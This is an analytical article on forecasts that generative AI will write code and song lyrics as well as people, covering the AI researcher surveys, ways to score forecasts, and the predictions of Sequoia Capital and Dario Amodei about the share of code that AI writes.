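# Will generative AI write code and lyrics as well as people? The forecasts, the evidence and how to judge them

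## What the claim says and what "human-level" can mean

Generative AI systems learn from many examples to produce new text, code, images or sound on request. Since the mid-2010s, researchers, investors and company heads have forecast when these systems will match people at programming and songwriting. The two crafts have little in common, and forecasts group them mostly because one system can attempt both. TechRadar's *AI is on the verge of mastering the creative arts*, an article about OpenAI's language model GPT-3, mentioned some HTML (the markup behind web pages) that a tester had generated with the model, and printed a comic poem about Elon Musk in the style of Dr. Seuss. In 2022, Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI*, an essay from a venture capital firm, listed both poetry and code among the things people create, and predicted that machines would do some creative work better than people.

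The usual claim is that AI will soon write code and lyrics as well as the average person. This is too vague to settle because it doesn't specify the task, the comparison group (the people whom the AI has to match), the judge, the threshold, the date or the probability. "Human-level" also has no definite meaning until a forecaster states a task, a comparison group and a measure. Without these, two people can disagree about whether a system is human-level without either being wrong.

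### How a model writes a program or a song

A large language model is a generative system trained to continue text. Its developers split a vast body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives a high probability to the token that came next. To answer a request, the finished model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Programs and lyrics are both text, so the model produces a sorting function and a chorus in the same way. AI Magazine (2023) describes code completion, the simplest coding aid, as predicting the next piece of code.

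Code is easier to check automatically than lyrics. Model developers can run a generated program against tests and use the result in training as a verifiable reward, a signal that a machine can check. Coding systems can also run their own drafts and use the error messages to revise them. Software tests can't measure whether a verse is dull, so for lyrics developers need ratings from people, or a second model trained to imitate such ratings.

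The song generator Suno turns a typed description into a clip with instruments, lyrics and vocals within seconds, according to Tom's Guide's *5 ways AI will revolutionize art, science and media*. Users can also paste in their own words for Suno to set to music and sing, and a listener can't tell from the recording alone whether the lyrics came from the user or the system. A song from such a generator is therefore evidence about AI lyrics only if somebody has established who wrote the words.

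### Filling the blanks

"Writing code" can mean writing quicksort, a textbook sorting method that fits in a dozen lines, or the bug-free 10,000-line program that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed as one of five tests for general intelligence. Lyrics range as widely, from a birthday verse to the words of a hit. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, on surveys that asked AI researchers when AI would reach such milestones, lists two items for songs: one good enough to reach the US Top 40, and one that nobody could tell from a Taylor Swift song. These tasks have different judges, and a system could succeed at one and fail at the other.

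A machine can test whether a program works, but people have to judge lyrics, and it matters a good deal whether those people are fans, critics or other songwriters. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out a Google DeepMind scheme for testing AI against human abilities, and they do not include creativity as a separate ability. They note that people commonly expect creative work to be new and good, and that "good" is subjective and differs from field to field.

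The probability is the part of a forecast most easily left out. The World Economic Forum's *AI will write a best-seller by 2049, experts predict* (2018) listed a Top 40 pop song under "2027-2028", as a milestone that AI "is expected" to reach. The experts behind that list had given probabilities, and those were the years by which their combined forecast gave only an even chance, 50%, that such a system would be feasible, whether or not anyone used it.

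### Which humans?

The average person writes neither programs nor songs. In the National Endowment for the Arts' *Arts Participation Patterns in 2022* (2023), 2.0% of US adults reported that they had designed, coded or created any game, software or tool in the past year, and 6.9% that they had done any creative writing. Because the survey was about the arts, people who program for a living may well have answered no to the coding question, and there was no separate question about songwriting. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Creative Writing* puts the share of adults who do creative writing between 6 and 7% over the four decades from 1982. For Europe, Eurostat's *EU girls excel in digital skills, but trail in coding* (2026) gives a broader measure of programming. In 2025, 14.9% of internet users aged 16 to 19 had written code in the previous three months. The share among girls was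 10.0%, which was still higher than in the general population.

This makes the average person an odd yardstick for code. Suppose one adult in ten can program. A system that coded better than every non-programmer but worse than every programmer would still rank at the 90th percentile of adults. Lyrics are different, since almost anyone can write a few rhyming lines if pressed. Comparing AI with the general public therefore mostly means comparing its code with no code at all and its lyrics with weak ones. An AI could do better than the public at either task and still fall short of a working professional, and even further short of the best in the field.

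The best-known attempt to fix the yardstick came from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks). They graded performance separately from breadth, so the scale also works for a single task:

| Level | Performance required | Single-task systems placed there |
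|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2 Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | language models at short essays and simple coding |
| 3 Expert | at least the 90th percentile | image generators such as DALL-E 2 |
| 4 Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue |
| 5 Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

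From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill. So "as well as the average person", taken literally, describes level 1 for code, the lowest level for any AI, while most readers will take it to mean something like level 2. The scale has stayed in use longer than the systems it first graded. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers define and measure AI systems that act on their own, still uses the scale's thresholds.

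The definition is harder to apply to lyrics, because it is unclear who has "the relevant skill". For writing in English, Morris and colleagues count every adult who is literate and fluent. If a lyric is just a piece of English writing, its comparison group is most of the adult population of an English-speaking country, and level 2 is easy to reach. If the group is people who write songs, the same lyric may fall short. It is much easier to distinguish people who can program from those who can't.

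The placements in the table are also judgements. The authors call them approximate and say that classifying systems unambiguously would take a standard set of tasks, which did not yet exist. Their "Competent" rating for simple coding, dated September 2023, was not a measured percentile. A measured percentile was available for AlphaCode, a DeepMind system. AI Magazine reported that it outperformed 45.7% of programmers in online contests with at least 5,000 participants, and DeepMind compared it to an average human programmer with about a year of training. Taken at face value, 45.7% is just below the median, and so below "Competent". But people who enter programming contests are not a random sample of programmers, and contest puzzles are a small part of what programmers do.

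Other researchers compare AI with different groups of people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult". Burnell and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Levels paper, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That is sensible for measuring abilities everyone has to some degree, such as memory, attention and reasoning. But in a programming test, many of these adults would leave the page blank.

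Advice on how to report human comparisons is more uniform than practice. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) tells researchers to specify which human population they are comparing a model with. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), gives full marks on this point only if developers state a human score and explain how they got it, including whether the people were average or expert. Burnell and colleagues also want people and AI to have the same instructions, response format and tools. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites a warning by the psychologist Chaz Firestone that a gap in scores may come from how testers gave the task to each side, and may tell us little about ability. For example, a programmer without a search engine, or a lyricist given only ten minutes, will do worse than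 the same person at work.

### Competence, indistinguishability, popularity, adoption

Even when the AI is compared with the right group of humans, people cite four different kinds of success as proof that it has caught up. Competence means doing the task as well as the comparison group, by the stated measure. Indistinguishability means that judges cannot tell the AI's work from a person's. Popularity means that an audience chooses the work, and adoption means that people use the tool.

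Work can pass for human without being good. A function may have the tidy layout and sensible names of a professional's code and still crash on an empty list. Fans might mistake a machine's imitation of Taylor Swift for a song she left off an album. That would show that it resembles her work but not that it is good, since she may have left songs off because they were weak. Morris and colleagues argue that the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers, often shows in practice how easily people are fooled.

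Popularity is no more reliable a guide. In 2016, software builds broke around the world when a programmer withdrew left-pad, a free package that many projects depended on. Its eleven lines of code add characters to the front of a string, and a beginner could have written them. A song can chart because of its tune, its singer or listeners' curiosity, and a person wrote the lyrics for some of the AI songs that charted.

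Adoption figures are especially common for code. Sequoia Capital reported that GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, was generating nearly 40% of the code in projects where it was installed, and Forrester's *Predictions 2023* forecast that AI would write 10% of the world's code and tests. Neither figure measures how hard that code was to write or how much of it programmers had to repair. The lyrics example is older. Fortune (2018) reports that David Bowie helped create the Verbasizer, a Mac program that shuffled sentences he typed in, and used it for his 1995 album *Outside*. Bowie was one of the most admired songwriters alive at the time, but the program he adopted could not have written a verse by itself.

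An AI can also produce competent work that nobody uses. Its solution to a contest puzzle may beat half the field and have no use afterwards. Its lyric could do as well as professional work in a blind test, where the judges don't know which texts came from an AI, and never be recorded. Morris and colleagues define their levels by what a system can do, whether or not anyone deploys it, because law, ethics and social habit can keep a capable system out of use.

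### Scoring a forecast

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. Here is the claim again as two forecasts, both invented, with the blanks filled:

| | Code | Lyrics |
|---|---|---|
| Task | add a requested feature to an unfamiliar software project | write a lyric on a given theme |
| Comparison group | programmers with two years of paid work | lyricists with a commercially released song |
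| Judge | hidden tests, then the project's maintainers, who don't know the author | 200 regular listeners, reading the words in a blind test |
| Threshold | at least as many accepted changes as the median programmer | listeners prefer the AI's lyric in at least half the pairs |
| Date | end of 2028 | end of 2028 |
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.6 |

People could still disagree about whether to count the AI's first attempt or the best of twenty that a person picked out. That choice could decide whether the forecast comes true, because, as Burnell and colleagues note, one system can give wildly different results when it repeats the same task. People could also disagree about whether the forecast is wrong or void if nobody runs the test by the end of 2028. The forecaster has to write down the rule beforehand, because afterwards everyone will prefer one answer or the other.

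The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If both forecasts fail, the code forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and the lyrics forecast scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, so the more confident forecast does worse. If both come true, they score 0.04 and 0.16, and the more confident forecast does better. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25 every time.

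Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to announce what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and announces *p*, the forecaster's expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

A single miss proves little, since events with a probability of 0.8 should fail to happen one time in five. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, can only be judged over many forecasts. If eight out of ten forecasts at 0.8 come true, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level and the average Brier score is 0.16. If only five come true, the average is 0.34, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. Saying that AI "will" do something by a given year amounts to giving it a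 probability of 1, so if it doesn't happen, the forecast scores 1, the worst possible score.

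## The surveys that asked AI researchers about code and songs

The research group AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. It asks people who publish AI research when machines will be able to do particular tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Two of the original 32 tasks were to produce a song, and another was to write a short Python program. Each answer gives a date and a probability, while most forecasts about AI and creative work don't give both. None of the questions is about lyrics alone.

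### Who answered

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round of the survey, sent in 2016 to 1,634 researchers who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second round, which put almost identical questions to researchers who had recently published at the same conferences (NIPS had been renamed NeurIPS). The third round drew on six publication venues. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team reached 18,459 working email addresses and offered every participant $50, after a pilot that compared paid with unpaid invitations. The team ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian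 business news site Portfolio, reports the fourth round's headline results but no dates for code or songs.

| Round | Venues | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% |
| June–August 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues ran another follow-up in 2019 and published it in 2022, but AI Impacts notes that they changed many of the questions. A shift in the forecast dates could therefore come from those changes, so their survey doesn't belong in the series.

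Far fewer people answered each question than took the surveys. In 2016 the organisers gave each task to a random subset of respondents, so 36 people answered about the Python program, 38 about a Top 40 song and 41 about an imitation of Taylor Swift. In 2023 each person answered questions about four of the 39 tasks, which produced around 250 estimates per task.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who don't respond hold different views. In 2016 the respondents had fewer citations on average than a sample of non-respondents (2,740 against 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI, which is some reassurance. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method by the survey's lead author Katja Grace, says the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid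 attracting people with strong opinions about AI's dangers. A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), still lists selection as a weakness of such surveys, because they may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

Portfolio reports that the organisers of the fourth round think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey recruits. This is a particular concern for code, because those companies' employees see new coding models before anyone else does.

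### What counted as success

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents in 2023 were told to count a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. An AI doing the task would show that it was feasible, but a forecast could also come true without anyone noticing, because labs may not have tried.

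The coding question from 2016 asks for concise, efficient and readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort. It names no comparison group. For the Top 40 song, the system must output the whole song as an audio file. The imitation task requires a song that can pass as a new song by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. Both song tasks therefore include melody, singing and production. A respondent would have answered "ten years" if they thought either lyrics or convincing vocals were ten years off, even if they thought the other was nearly solved.

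In 2023 the organisers added seven tasks, among them building a payment-processing site from scratch without human help. These are the dates at which the respondents' combined forecast reached 50%:

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code, such as quicksort | 8.2 years (2024) | 2025 | by 2033 |
| Payment-processing site | not asked | not asked | by 2028 |
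| US Top 40 song | 11.4 years (2027) | 2029 | by 2033 |
| Song indistinguishable from a new one by Taylor Swift | 10.8 years (2027) | 2027 | by 2028 |

The 2016 figures come from the original paper's table and the 2022 dates from Asterisk. For 2023, Grace and colleagues list the payment site and the imitation song among the tasks that AI has at least an even chance of doing by 2028. The two 2033 entries are only upper limits, because the paper lists the six tasks that respondents put more than ten years away, and neither quicksort nor the Top 40 song is among them.

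Other accounts give different years for the song forecasts in the 2016 survey. Asterisk gives 2026 for both songs, while the World Economic Forum gives 2027-2028 for the Top 40 song. Both can be right, because they report different statistics. AI Impacts' *Automation of music production* (2017) gives the typical raw answer from people who were asked for a year, which was ten years for either song, or 2026. The original paper combines everybody's answers to get 11.4 and 10.8 years, which lead to 2027. For Python, Asterisk has the later date, 2026, while the original table has 8.2 years, or 2024. Asterisk's date is probably a raw answer of ten years as well.

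The same survey answers can yield different dates. Portfolio gives 2059 as the 2022 forecast for human-level AI, but Grace and colleagues now give 2060 because they made small changes to their code and cleaned the data differently. A one-year difference between two accounts of these surveys therefore means very little.

### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for each task. Half of them say in how many years the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance at fixed times, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

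The analysts then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a family of curves for waiting times, and two numbers, a shape and a scale, determine each curve. Its cumulative form starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that person *i*'s curve gives to the task being feasible within *t* years, the combined forecast is the mean over all *n* people:

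*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

The published "median" is the *t* at which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%, not the date that the middle respondent gave. Suppose one person gives a task a 90% chance by 2030 and another gives it 10%. The mean is 50%, so the median of the combined forecast is 2030, although neither person thinks the chances are even.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points exactly but usually not through three. When the survey fixed the probabilities and asked for years, the typical raw answers for the Top 40 song were 10% within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. A gamma curve through the last two points gives about 15% at five years instead of 10%. That distortion is mild, but *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, reports much worse ones. One respondent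 put the chance of an event within 150 years at 90%, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

Such errors have little effect on the combined forecasts. Adamczewski tried more flexible curves that match all three points and got almost the same results. Using the median probability for each year instead of the mean changed the results considerably, and he has very little confidence that either method is better.

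### Ten years or twenty

The organisers assign the two forms of the question at random, so they should get roughly the same forecast from both. They did not get it for the Top 40 song in 2016:

| Form of the question | Top 40 song | Taylor Swift imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance is 10%, 50%, 90% | 5, 10, 20 | 5, 10, 20 |
| Chance within 10, 20, 50 years | 27.5%, 50%, 90% | 60%, 75%, 99% |

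People asked to name a year typically put the 50% point for AI writing a Top 40 song ten years away, in 2026. People asked to name a probability typically didn't reach 50% until twenty years out, in 2036. At 90%, the gap grew from ten years to thirty, with the first group reaching that level in 2036 and the second in 2066. Each group had about 19 people, so some of this could be chance, but the pattern recurs in much larger samples. In 2023, the 50% point for AI that outperforms people at every task was 17 years away when people were asked for a year and 34 years away when they were asked for a probability. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

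The difference is large enough that a researcher's apparent accuracy could depend on which form of the question they received. For the Top 40 forecast for 2026, a probability of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, while a probability of 27.5% gets 0.53 if the task was feasible by then and 0.08 if it wasn't.

On the Taylor Swift question, respondents given fixed years were more optimistic than the other group at ten years (60% against 50%) but less optimistic at twenty (75% against 90%). They had spread their probability over a longer period, which a single date doesn't show. The usual summary that fixed years produce later dates therefore doesn't fully describe these answers.

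Another change of wording produces an even wider gap. Respondents give much earlier dates for when AI will outperform people at every *task* than for when every *occupation* will be fully automatable. The dates were 2047 and 2116 in the 2023 survey, and 2042 and 2098 in the fourth round. In 2023 the organisers also asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", which includes programmers, with 91 answers. Arts, entertainment and media came fifth with 39.

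The researchers who gave an AI at least an even chance of building a payment site within five years also thought computing jobs would be among the last to disappear. The two views are compatible because building a site is one task within a job, and the computing category includes mathematicians as well as programmers. Respondents may also have been thinking of their own work. Readers could get opposite impressions of what AI researchers expect, depending on which result a journalist quoted.

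### How the dates held up

In June 2023 the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 forecasts in Asterisk. For each task, he compared the year an AI first did it, as best he and other judges could tell, with the year by which respondents had given it a 50% chance of happening. The 2016 respondents did well. Six tasks came earlier than they had expected and six later, and only one result, AI's failure to beat people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range. One of the early tasks was Quicksort, which Alexander dates to 2021, five years before the 2026 forecast in his list and about three years before the date in the original paper.

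The even split is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the six early successes are transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from a video, but Alexander marks both as not yet done in his list for the 2022 survey. Without them, the 2016 tally is four early and six late. The count was also made in June 2023, before many of the forecast dates had arrived. The 2016 survey gave a date of 2026 for fifteen of the 32 tasks. All six early successes came from that group, and the other nine couldn't yet be counted as early or late. That date has now arrived, and both song tasks are among the nine, so a fair count would have to include them. How they are counted depends on the charts and the listening tests.

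The 2022 respondents did far worse by Alexander's count. Nine tasks came earlier than they had expected, and none came on time or late. AI had done three of the nine before the survey went out. It won at poker in 2019, and in 2021 it sorted unfamiliar images into classes and wrote quicksort. Respondents predicted 2027 for poker and 2025 for the other two. ChatGPT met five more milestones about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected those to take four to ten years.

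The timing of this count matters too. The earliest date in the 2022 list was 2024, so when nine tasks were counted as early in June 2023, none could have been late. A better measure is how many tasks arrived by a date to which respondents had given less than a 10% chance. Eight of the nine did, but if the respondents were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks should ever arrive that early. The five ChatGPT milestones were hardly independent surprises, though, since one system met them all.

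The most damaging result for the respondents is that they failed to recognise what AI had already done. Alexander considers the excuse that they suspected a trick, since nobody expects a survey to ask when something in the past will happen. He replies that the ChatGPT milestones had not yet been reached at the time of the survey, so those questions involved no trick, yet respondents gave them much the same distant dates as any other hard task.

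### Do researchers give a customary distance?

Alexander's explanation is that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a task of that difficulty, rather than calculating a date, and would choose the same number in any year. Someone who says "six years" in 2016 means 2022, while someone who says it in 2022 means 2028. If AI does the task in 2023, the first answer looks much better than the second, although both people put equally little thought into it.

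If respondents always say a task is the same number of years away, their predicted dates should have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. If they have a particular year in mind and learn nothing new, the dates shouldn't have moved at all. Across the 32 tasks, Alexander found a median shift of three years, halfway between the two.

His explanation fits the code and song tasks less well than it fits that average. By his dates, the forecast for Python moved from 2026 to 2025, the one for the Taylor Swift imitation from 2026 to 2027, and the one for the Top 40 song from 2026 to 2029. The time between the survey and the forecast date shrank from ten years to three, five and seven years, respectively.

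His lists do show that people like round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 tasks were forecast to be exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were forecast to be exactly five years away. This supports the idea that respondents were guessing rather than calculating. But it counts against the idea that they always forecast the same number of years ahead, because the most common forecast fell from ten years to five, which moved the predicted date only from 2026 to 2027.

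Later rounds are stronger evidence against the idea that the forecast dates stay a fixed number of years away. If they did, every date would have moved one year later between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Instead, Grace and colleagues found that the dates for the 32 tasks moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. The forecast for the broadest question, when AI will outperform people at every task, moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the fourth round, so the distance fell from 45 years to 18.

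The evidence better supports a more modest explanation than Alexander's. It suggests that many respondents guessed in round numbers and were slow to notice what AI could already do, then moved their dates once ChatGPT had made the progress hard to miss. Alexander's explanation could still be right if people fall back on a customary number of years only when there is no news, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 were news. But adding that condition makes the explanation much harder to refute.

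### The coding milestones in 2026

Alexander's verdict that AI could write quicksort by 2021 depends on the wording of the question. His list shortens it to writing Python code "to implement algorithms like quicksort". The full version in Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey adds that the system gets only a specification of what a sorted list is and several examples of lists going through quicksort. A large language model's training data normally includes many finished quicksort programs, so the model may be reproducing one when it writes quicksort on request.

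On a strict reading, then, the demonstration is contaminated, and a proper test would need a model that had never seen the algorithm in code. Some of the 2022 respondents who answered 2025 may have had this in mind, rather than overlooking something that had already happened. But the strict reading matters less in practice than it once did. Recall alone can't easily explain AlphaCode's results in programming contests, where the puzzles are new to the entrants, and quicksort is far easier than most of those puzzles. If the question is whether a person can ask for a simple algorithm and get readable, working Python, AI met the milestone years before the 2024 date in the original table.

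The payment site is harder to grade. The forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2028, which hasn't arrived, and the site becoming feasible in 2026 would not prove that forecast right or wrong. The phrase could also cover very different amounts of work. A shop's checkout page that passes card details to an existing payment company is a small project with thousands of public examples. A service that moves the money itself has to store sensitive data, withstand attacks, handle refunds and failed transfers, and keep correct accounts when two requests arrive at once.

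The feasibility definition is easier to meet in both cases, since it requires only that a leading lab could succeed with a year of deliberate effort. By that standard, the checkout page is almost certainly feasible in October 2026. The full service probably is too, but this is a judgement, not a test result. A few successful payments would not prove it, because a site can pass every ordinary test and still leak card numbers. In a convincing test, an AI would build the service from a written request, with no human edits to the code, and paid independent security testers would then try to break in.

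## Two industry forecasts: Sequoia in 2022 and Amodei in 2025

Unlike the researchers in those surveys, who were asked for dates and probabilities, people in the AI industry choose their own wording, and they often earn money if others believe them. Two of their forecasts are specific enough to check. In September 2022, investors at Sequoia Capital published a timetable for text and code that ran to 2030. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Neither forecast mentions lyrics.

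### Sequoia's timetable

Sonya Huang and Pat Grady, two partners at the firm, wrote the essay with help from GPT-3, which they credit with whole sentences and paragraphs. Their timetable is a chart with a row for each kind of output and a column for each date. In paraphrase, these are its forecasts for text and code:

| Year | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | models tuned for specialist fields, such as scientific papers, get good | more programming languages and more specialist fields |
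| 2025 | final drafts better than the average human's | a draft product from a written description |
| 2030 | final drafts better than professional writers' | a finished product from a written description, better than full-time developers' |

Only the text row uses the average human as a benchmark. The code row goes straight from drafts to a comparison with full-time developers, which makes sense because the average human doesn't program. The chart has no probabilities, so nobody can give it a Brier score, and Sequoia Capital describes the part from 2025 onwards as "just a guess".

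Sequoia's chart forecasts how good AI's work will be, but second-hand accounts blur this. According to a caption in The Decoder's *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI* (2022), the firm expected that by 2030 AI would either take over most human work on code, language and images or support all of it. A forecast that AI will either replace or complement people is hard to prove wrong, and whether AI replaces workers also depends on prices, laws and employers.

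The essay has changed since 2022. In *AI创作,一门万亿美元的大生意?*, a copy that the Chinese site Huxiu posted on 28 September 2022, Huang and Grady (2022) describe video and 3D models as "further behind" and expect the first foundational ones within one or two years. In the version on Sequoia's site, research organisations are already releasing them. The change may be an innocent update, and it doesn't affect the forecasts for text or code, but anyone grading an old forecast should work from a dated copy.

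### Grading the timetable

The two 2023 entries could hardly have failed. Coding models were bound to handle more languages a year later, and the entry on specialist models set no threshold for "good". Companies were trying to build such models. Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI's Act Two*, a follow-up published a year after the essay, mentions Harvey, which was building custom language models for elite law firms. This shows there was a market for specialist models, but not how well they wrote.

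The 2025 entry for code came true, at least on a lenient reading. By the end of that year, a person could describe a simple web application to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code by itself, and get a working first version. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, the programmer Simon Willison says it was entirely correct in 2023, and for most of 2024, to say that language models wrote garbage code, but that this stopped being true in 2025. Huang and Grady deserve some credit, because in 2022 the usual coding assistant only completed a programmer's lines. But they set themselves an easy target, because they didn't specify how large the product had to be and a draft is allowed to have faults.

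Nobody can grade the 2025 entry for text as written, because Huang and Grady don't say what kind of writing they mean, who would judge it, or whether the average human is an average adult or an average person who writes. The forecast has almost certainly come true if the task is a cover letter and the comparison group is all adults, but this is much less clear if the task is a short story and the comparison group is people who write stories. In a mid-2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said that models were close to a high professional level in maths and code but had made less progress on subjective tasks. He considered this a temporary obstacle.

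The 2030 entries can come true early but can't be proved wrong before then. Their wording will make them hard to judge. "Better than full-time developers" could mean better than the median developer or better than all of them, and it could refer to the finished product or to the cost and speed of making it. Whether AI writes better than professional writers may depend on how people set it up. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports the main result stated in its title, but also cites earlier research in which AI that had only been given a prompt could not match trained writers at literary work.

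Sequoia Capital also reviewed its own forecast. Its 2023 follow-up lists speed as the first thing it got wrong, because the firm had expected to wait "nearly a decade" for "intern-level code generation". This doesn't fit the chart very well, which had AI drafting products after three years and beating full-time developers after eight. An intern is normally well below a full-time developer. The firm seems to have remembered its forecast as more cautious than it was, which makes the progress since then look more surprising. Its evidence that progress had been faster than expected was a set of synthetic voices and an AI film festival, which have nothing to do with code.

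Huang and Grady went further in Sequoia Capital's *2026*. They told readers that their dreams for 2030 had "just become possible for 2026" and called coding agents the first example of AGI. They also admitted that they had not been able to define AGI, so their announcement can't show whether AI now builds better products than full-time developers.

### "90 percent of the code"

Amodei made his forecast on 10 March 2025, while answering a question about jobs. The transcript is in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said he thought that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may be" writing "essentially all of the code".

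The deadline for the first forecast was therefore 10 September 2025, and for the second 10 March 2026. He gave no probability for either. The "70 or 80 percent" confidence he stated earlier in the conversation was for a much broader forecast that within about two to four years models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and could do any remote work.

He also said programmers would still have to specify what the program was for, make the overall design decisions, fit the new code to other people's and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as people had to do these tasks, but he thought it would eventually take them over too.

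Company figures rose quickly, but not quickly enough to meet Amodei's forecast. Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 25% in October 2024, 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote over 80% of the code merged (accepted into the main copy of a program) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

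Nobody counts all the code in the world, but a company that builds coding models is likely to adopt them earlier than a bank or a hospital. If about half of Google's new code came from AI in the fall of 2025, the share for the world was almost certainly below 90% in September. The forecast of "essentially all" by March 2026 failed too, since a quarter of Google's new code still didn't come from AI a month later. The first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 if "I think we'll be there" meant a probability of 0.8, and the second gets 0.25 if "may be" meant 0.5.

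Amodei reads his first forecast more narrowly. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that it had come true at some places, including Anthropic, and that writing 90% of the lines was a very weak criterion. He distinguished this from doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, and that from needing 90% fewer engineers. These distinctions are sound and consistent with what he said in March 2025 about the programmer's remaining work. The qualification "at some places" is harder to accept, because he had described a world in which AI wrote 90% of the code, to an audience that wanted to know about employment, and hadn't limited the claim to companies like his own. Even Anthropic reported "over 80%" in May 2026, which is an odd way to describe a share that had already passed 90%, unless the company was counting differently.

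Amodei's forecast was still right about the direction, and the change was very fast. At Google, the ratio of AI-generated to other code went from 1:3 to 1:1 in about a year, and then to 3:1 in about six months. A 90% share is a ratio of 9:1, which requires one more tripling. If that takes between six months and a year, Google will reach 90% between October 2026 and April 2027, 13 to 19 months after Amodei's deadline. This is only a rough estimate of how far off his timing was, because it relies on three rounded figures and Google may have changed how it counts.

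### What a share of code counts

Companies report these shares themselves because their code is private, and so are the records of which lines came from an AI tool. They also have no common counting rule. Sequoia's figure of nearly 40% for GitHub Copilot covered only the projects where programmers had installed it, while Google's figures are for new code across the company.

In an invented example, a programmer at an online shop merges 500 new lines of code to add a refund feature. An AI drafts 450 of those lines, and the programmer types the other 50 and rewrites 100 of the AI's. The AI also writes 1,500 lines of temporary scripts, which the programmer deletes. A second team at the shop merges 500 lines the same week without using AI.

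| What the shop counts | AI's lines | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| merged lines that the AI drafted | 450 of 500 | 90% |
| merged lines that the AI drafted and nobody changed | 350 of 500 | 70% |
| all lines written for the feature, including deleted scripts | 1,950 of 2,000 | 97.5% |
| merged lines from both teams | 450 of 1,000 | 45% |

The shop could truthfully announce any of these numbers, and most readers would take each to mean the same thing.

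None of them is a share of the work. Suppose the programmer spent the time as follows, and that the second column shows how long the same feature would have taken without AI:

| Activity | Hours with AI | Hours without AI |
|---|---|---|
| agreeing the refund rules with the accounts department | 2 | 2 |
| designing the feature | 1 | 1 |
| instructing the AI | 1 | 0 |
| writing and rewriting code by hand | 1 | 6 |
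| checking and testing | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 11 |

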